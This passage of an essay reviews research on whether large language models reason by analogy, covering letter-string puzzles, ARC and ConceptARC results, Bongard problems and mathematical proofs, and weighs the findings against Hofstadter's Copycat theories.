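Researchers can test some of Mitchell's doubts directly, because the letter-string puzzles she and Hofstadter used in the 1980s are all text. They can give a language model a puzzle such as "abc changes to abd; what does ijk change to?" and compare its answer with people's answers. Keith Holyoak, whose ACME program Hofstadter had attacked in 1995, was among the first to do this on a large scale.

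### GPT-3 against undergraduates

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave several kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3 and to students at the University of California at Los Angeles. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2023. The letter strings, which 57 students solved, involved six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter by its successor, deleting a repeated letter, or sorting the letters into order. In the plainest problems, the two strings differed only in their letters. Harder ones added up to three complications, which the authors call generalizations:

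```
plain               abcd → abce     ijkl → ?
groups              abcd → abce     iijjkkll → ?
reversed            abcd → abce     lkji → ?
letters to words    abc  → abd      cold cool warm → ?
```

The expected answer to the last of these is "cold cool hot". The analogy moves from the alphabet to temperature, the kind of step that Forbus and his colleagues had said a program confined to letters could not show.

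GPT-3 did better than the average student, with 1.76 times the odds of giving the right answer. If the students had got 60 per cent right, GPT-3 would have got about 73 per cent. Most of the lead came from the plain problems. Extra generalizations made the problems harder for both, and GPT-3 tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as the students did.

Another 40 students solved "digit matrices", a text version of Raven's pattern puzzles:

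```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

The missing number here is 6. Harder matrices combine several rules. GPT-3 again beat the students' average, although the best student solved every problem. Webb and colleagues had invented the format, so GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained to do so.

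### Scrambled alphabets

Hofstadter's puzzles had been on web pages for years, so GPT-3 had probably seen some of them in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore used an invented alphabet, which they printed above each puzzle. They also widened the steps from one letter to two. In this example, dots replace the letters that play no part:

```
alphabet    x y l k w b ... t n j r q a ...
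example     x y l k → x y l b
puzzle      t n j r → ?
```

In this alphabet, b comes two places after k and a comes two places after r, so the answer is t n j a. The 121 University of Washington students tested did well on such puzzles, but GPT-3 got fewer than 10 per cent right on four of the six kinds of change. It kept up with the students only on deleting a repeated letter and on sorting, which don't require any letters that aren't already in the string.

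Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with 263 people and three models. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2 to 20 letters and made others from symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all the alphabets, including the normal one.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
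|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49 | 35 | 45 |
| One | 36 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| Two | 32 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| Three | 26 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

On the plain problems, the models' scores fell sharply as more letters were moved, while people's scores stayed fairly steady. The digit matrices gave a similar result. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81 per cent to 48 per cent, while people did slightly better. GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was, so it had not simply misread the format.

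They also found a bias in Webb and colleagues' own data. GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right 89 per cent of the time when the correct story came first and 61 per cent when it came second.

These results suggest that the early models relied heavily on the usual form of a problem. They are weaker evidence about slippage, the part of analogy-making that mattered most to Hofstadter. The plain problems need no slippage, because "last letter" and "successor" mean the same thing in both strings. Most of the problems that do need it involve generalizations, and people found those hard too.

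Part of that difficulty may have come from the scoring, since Webb and colleagues had accepted only one answer to each problem as correct, and Lewis and Mitchell used the same answers. If abcd changes to abce, someone could change lkji to mkji, by replacing the letter latest in the alphabet with the one after it, or to lkjh, by replacing the final letter with the next one in the descending sequence. Copycat's designers would have considered both answers reasonable and asked which was better.

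### Counting, and the newer models

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after r, a model has to locate r in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models were known to count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run small programs, it used them to look up the positions of letters without being told to, and its accuracy rose to about that of the human participants. Many of its remaining errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, as many human errors do.

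This is a good answer to the charge that GPT-4 could solve only puzzles resembling its training text, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, and filling a blank in the middle of a matrix takes no more counting than filling one in the corner.

Much of this dispute no longer applies to newer models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five of these models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems, giving each model 1,200 problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

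| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5 per cent that people scored on the two-letter problems in an earlier study by Webb's group. Newer models most likely do better because they can write out intermediate steps, which lets them count through the alphabet before they answer. Even with its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5.4 got 89 per cent of the one-letter problems right. Several other models had trouble finding and replacing a letter that was out of order. Qwen3.8-27B did this in only 3 per cent of the two-letter problems.

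Long and colleagues used only plain problems and a single scrambled alphabet that had been public since 2023. Their results show that the best models no longer depend on the normal alphabet, but not how well those models choose between competing ways of seeing a string such as mrrjjj.

### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The best-known test of abstraction with shapes is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Like Copycat, the solver has to work out which features of the examples matter.

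Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe a rapid rise in ARC scores in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The best program in the 2024 ARC contest solved about 54 per cent of the hidden puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 76 per cent of a similar set on a low setting and 88 per cent on a high setting. People had averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

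Chollet and his colleagues made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, but AI systems took little longer to score well on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal 2026) reports that the winning contest score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in December 2026. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. In March, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) had noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had no such limits, scored 85 per cent while the best contest entry was still at 24. The survey presented the gap as a sign that progress came as much from computing power as from better design. The December result has closed that gap, but it does not remove another concern raised in the survey, that scores may rise mainly because developers train systems on huge numbers of artificial puzzles.

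One of the leading contest systems seems to work somewhat like the programs Hofstadter's students built. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder 2026) describes how several copies of a language model work separately on the same puzzle. Each copy writes small programs that might solve the puzzle and tests them on the examples, and another component revises the candidate answers. The system scored 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In a related system for ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, the model also keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out, similar to the record Marshall gave Metacat.

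ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that systems are scored on how many actions they take to finish each level compared with a human baseline, so trying everything earns little credit. Scores depend greatly on how much a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9 per cent in a different set-up.

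An earlier result, reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), helps to explain the difference. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew long. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore reflect poor memory, and is by itself weak evidence that a model cannot form the right abstraction.

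### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The following puzzle simplifies one from ConceptARC, a collection that Mitchell and her colleagues published in 2023. The numbers stand for colours:

```
example    2 2 5 7 7  →  5
example    4 4 9 3 3  →  9
test       6 6 1 8 8  →  ?
```

Most people would pick the colour in the middle. Someone who picked the colour that appears only once would also answer 1, so the score would not show which rule they had used. The two rules give different answers on 1 6 6 8 8, where the middle colour is 6 but only 1 appears once.

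ConceptARC groups easy puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave its 480 tests to three models and asked them to state the rule for each answer. They then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea. For the results in the table, the models received the grids as numbers and could run code, while people saw pictures.

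| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

The models often found a pattern without extracting what Hofstadter would call the gist. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test, and the designers had assigned the colour numbers arbitrarily. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

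The difference between o3 and people may be smaller than the last column suggests. If 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came from other rules, o3 gave the right answer for the intended reason on at most 55 per cent of the tests. For people the figure is somewhere between 54 and 68 per cent, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. People might also have used odder rules if they had seen numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

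The models did much worse with pictures. o3 produced the right grid for only 29 per cent of the tests, although it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Scores can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. In August 2026, Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and she proposed six principles for better ones. She cared how a model reaches its answers because that affects how far people can trust it and how closely they need to supervise it.

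All three models in the ConceptARC study are now old. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues created 1,600 new puzzles based on the same 16 concepts and gave them to models with public weights. Each puzzle has three examples and ten tests. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the tests right. It solved at least one test in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

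A solver with a 63 per cent chance on every test would get all ten right in only about one puzzle in a hundred. Qwen3.5-27B managed this much more often, which suggests that it had found a dependable rule for some puzzles and only part of one for many others. It was best at locating the centre of something (83 per cent) and worst at counting (33 per cent) and at judging whether things were the same or different (36 per cent). Hofstadter's 1979 sketch of a Bongard program included a component for detecting sameness, called Sam. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people or the strongest commercial models on the new puzzles, so the study is more useful for understanding how models fail than for judging how well the best ones perform.

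### Bongard problems

Bongard problems make the same demands as ARC, with the added difficulty of reading a picture. *Bongard Problems* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces one by Hofstadter in which the curves on the left are longer than the straight lines and the curves on the right are shorter. The solver has to notice that length matters, compare a curve with a line, and ignore everything else about the drawings.

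Beger and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that accept images did poorly on Bongard's puzzles or variations of them. The main difficulty seemed to be seeing the drawings accurately, as it was for o3 when it was given ConceptARC problems as images. Those studies predate the strongest current models, so they are better evidence of what the difficulty was than of how large it is now.

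This diagnosis is awkward for Hofstadter, who argued with Chalmers and French in 1992 that perceiving a situation and reasoning about it are inseparable. If a model can state the right rule for a picture but fails to produce the right grid, abstraction can evidently succeed in part even when the model misreads the picture's details. Hofstadter could answer that the model still had to perceive the relevant shapes, at least roughly, to state the rule.

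### Proofs and research tasks

Puzzles are a poor guide to what the best models can do in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks of points and lines. OpenAI mentions that proof to show how odd the model's low ARC-AGI-3 score looked. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have copied them. The proofs are much stronger evidence that the models can handle new problems than any score on letter-string puzzles.

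Readers cannot tell from a proof how much analogy went into finding it. A mathematician may see that a problem resembles one from another field, or may try combinations of familiar techniques until one works. A machine can try far more combinations than a person can, and mathematics suits this kind of search because results can be checked.

Open-ended research requires more judgement about what matters. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that leading models reused existing ideas in research tasks and struggled to pick out the key findings. Their difficulty in picking out findings is close to what Hofstadter meant by a failure of gist extraction. By 2023 he thought models could recognize sour grapes in a conversation, but deciding which of many results deserves attention is a much larger version of the same task. Human researchers also reuse ideas, and they rarely decide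 alone what is important. Riley quotes Mitchell as saying that people's generality comes more from their "social embedding" than from their individual intelligence.

Together, the proof and Epoch AI's findings count against the view that models can only repeat their training text. They are also consistent with Hofstadter's view that finding a solution and seeing what is important are different abilities.

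### The case that language models support Hofstadter

Hofstadter argued in 1982 that thoughts emerge statistically from huge numbers of small events that are not themselves thoughts. A language model fits this description well. It produces each word through billions of simple arithmetic operations, and no programmer wrote a rule for matching the alphabet with temperatures. The symbolic systems he criticized never handled analogies in as many subjects as language models do.

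Some evidence suggests that models generalize by analogy even when they form a single word. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) gave a language model invented adjectives and tested whether it formed nouns from them with "-ity" or "-ness". For kinds of adjective where English has no firm rule, comparison with similar known words predicted the model's choices better than a set of rules did. This resembles Hofstadter's account of how people extend a word such as "shadow", though on a much smaller scale.

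Webb and colleagues also suggested in their 2024 reply that language models might depend on analogy to learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without any change to their connections. If so, analogy is close to the core of what a language model does.

Researchers have also found traces of abstract concepts inside the networks. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the three examples in each puzzle. They then compared puzzles in sets of three, where two used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and the third used a different one. In the network's middle layers, the two that shared an operation produced more similar activity in 73 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. The figure was still 72 per cent for puzzles that looked alike. The network therefore had something like a concept of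 recolouring that covered many different scenes and that nobody had programmed. Mondorf and colleagues had not yet shown that the network uses it to solve the puzzles.

Hodges adds that people who dismiss language models as mere pattern-matchers should find no support in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, because Hofstadter put pattern recognition near the core of intelligence. That is fair, although Hofstadter still dismissed the models of 2018 and 2022.

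### The case that they count against him

Most of this evidence supports an idea that Hofstadter shared with the connectionists, and language models descend from their networks, not from his programs. What set him apart was his view of the machinery, and nobody built a Slipnet, codelets or Copycat's kind of temperature into GPT-3 or GPT-5.4. (Language models do have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, but it does not fall as they make sense of a problem.)

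GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that required changing "next letter" to "next temperature", although it lacked the explicit conceptual cores that Hofstadter and Mitchell had thought slippage required. Copycat could have made that change only if someone had first added temperatures to its Slipnet.

Findings about how the models draw analogies do not especially favour Copycat either. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined how language models match stories that share a structure but few words. The structure became easier to detect in the middle layers, and the models did better when the words of one story lined up closely with their counterparts in the other. This seems closer to Gentner's structure mapping than to Hofstadter's account of conceptual slippage, although slippage could also produce this kind of alignment.

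Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a hand-designed program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain a grid puzzle, guided by pattern-matchers that look for familiar features. It solves 13 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at very low cost, far below the scores of the best systems based on language models. But when its designers combined it with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, the combination solved 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the winning entry. Hand-designed components can therefore still improve results, as Frieder's files of rejected hypotheses also suggest.

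Hofstadter's defenders can reply that the machinery may have formed during training. In 2024, Anthropic showed that a concept inside a network can be easier to isolate than he and Mitchell expected, by making Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. They can also point out that Copycat was a model of human thought, while language models learned from text in which people had already made many analogies. A machine that learns to continue such text doesn't have to make analogies the way its writers did, so its success doesn't show whether Copycat describes human thought correctly.

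Researchers could adapt French's method in Tabletop to test whether a language model has machinery like Copycat's. They could add pressures to a new letter-string puzzle one at a time, as he added spoons and forks to the table, and measure how the probability of each answer changes. They could also look for an internal pattern that corresponds to "opposite" and amplify it, as Anthropic did with the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. If this made both "first" slip to "last" and "successor" slip to "predecessor" more easily, as activating *opposite* does in Copycat, training would have produced something like a Slipnet. If the two slippages responded independently, the model would resemble Copycat only in its answers.
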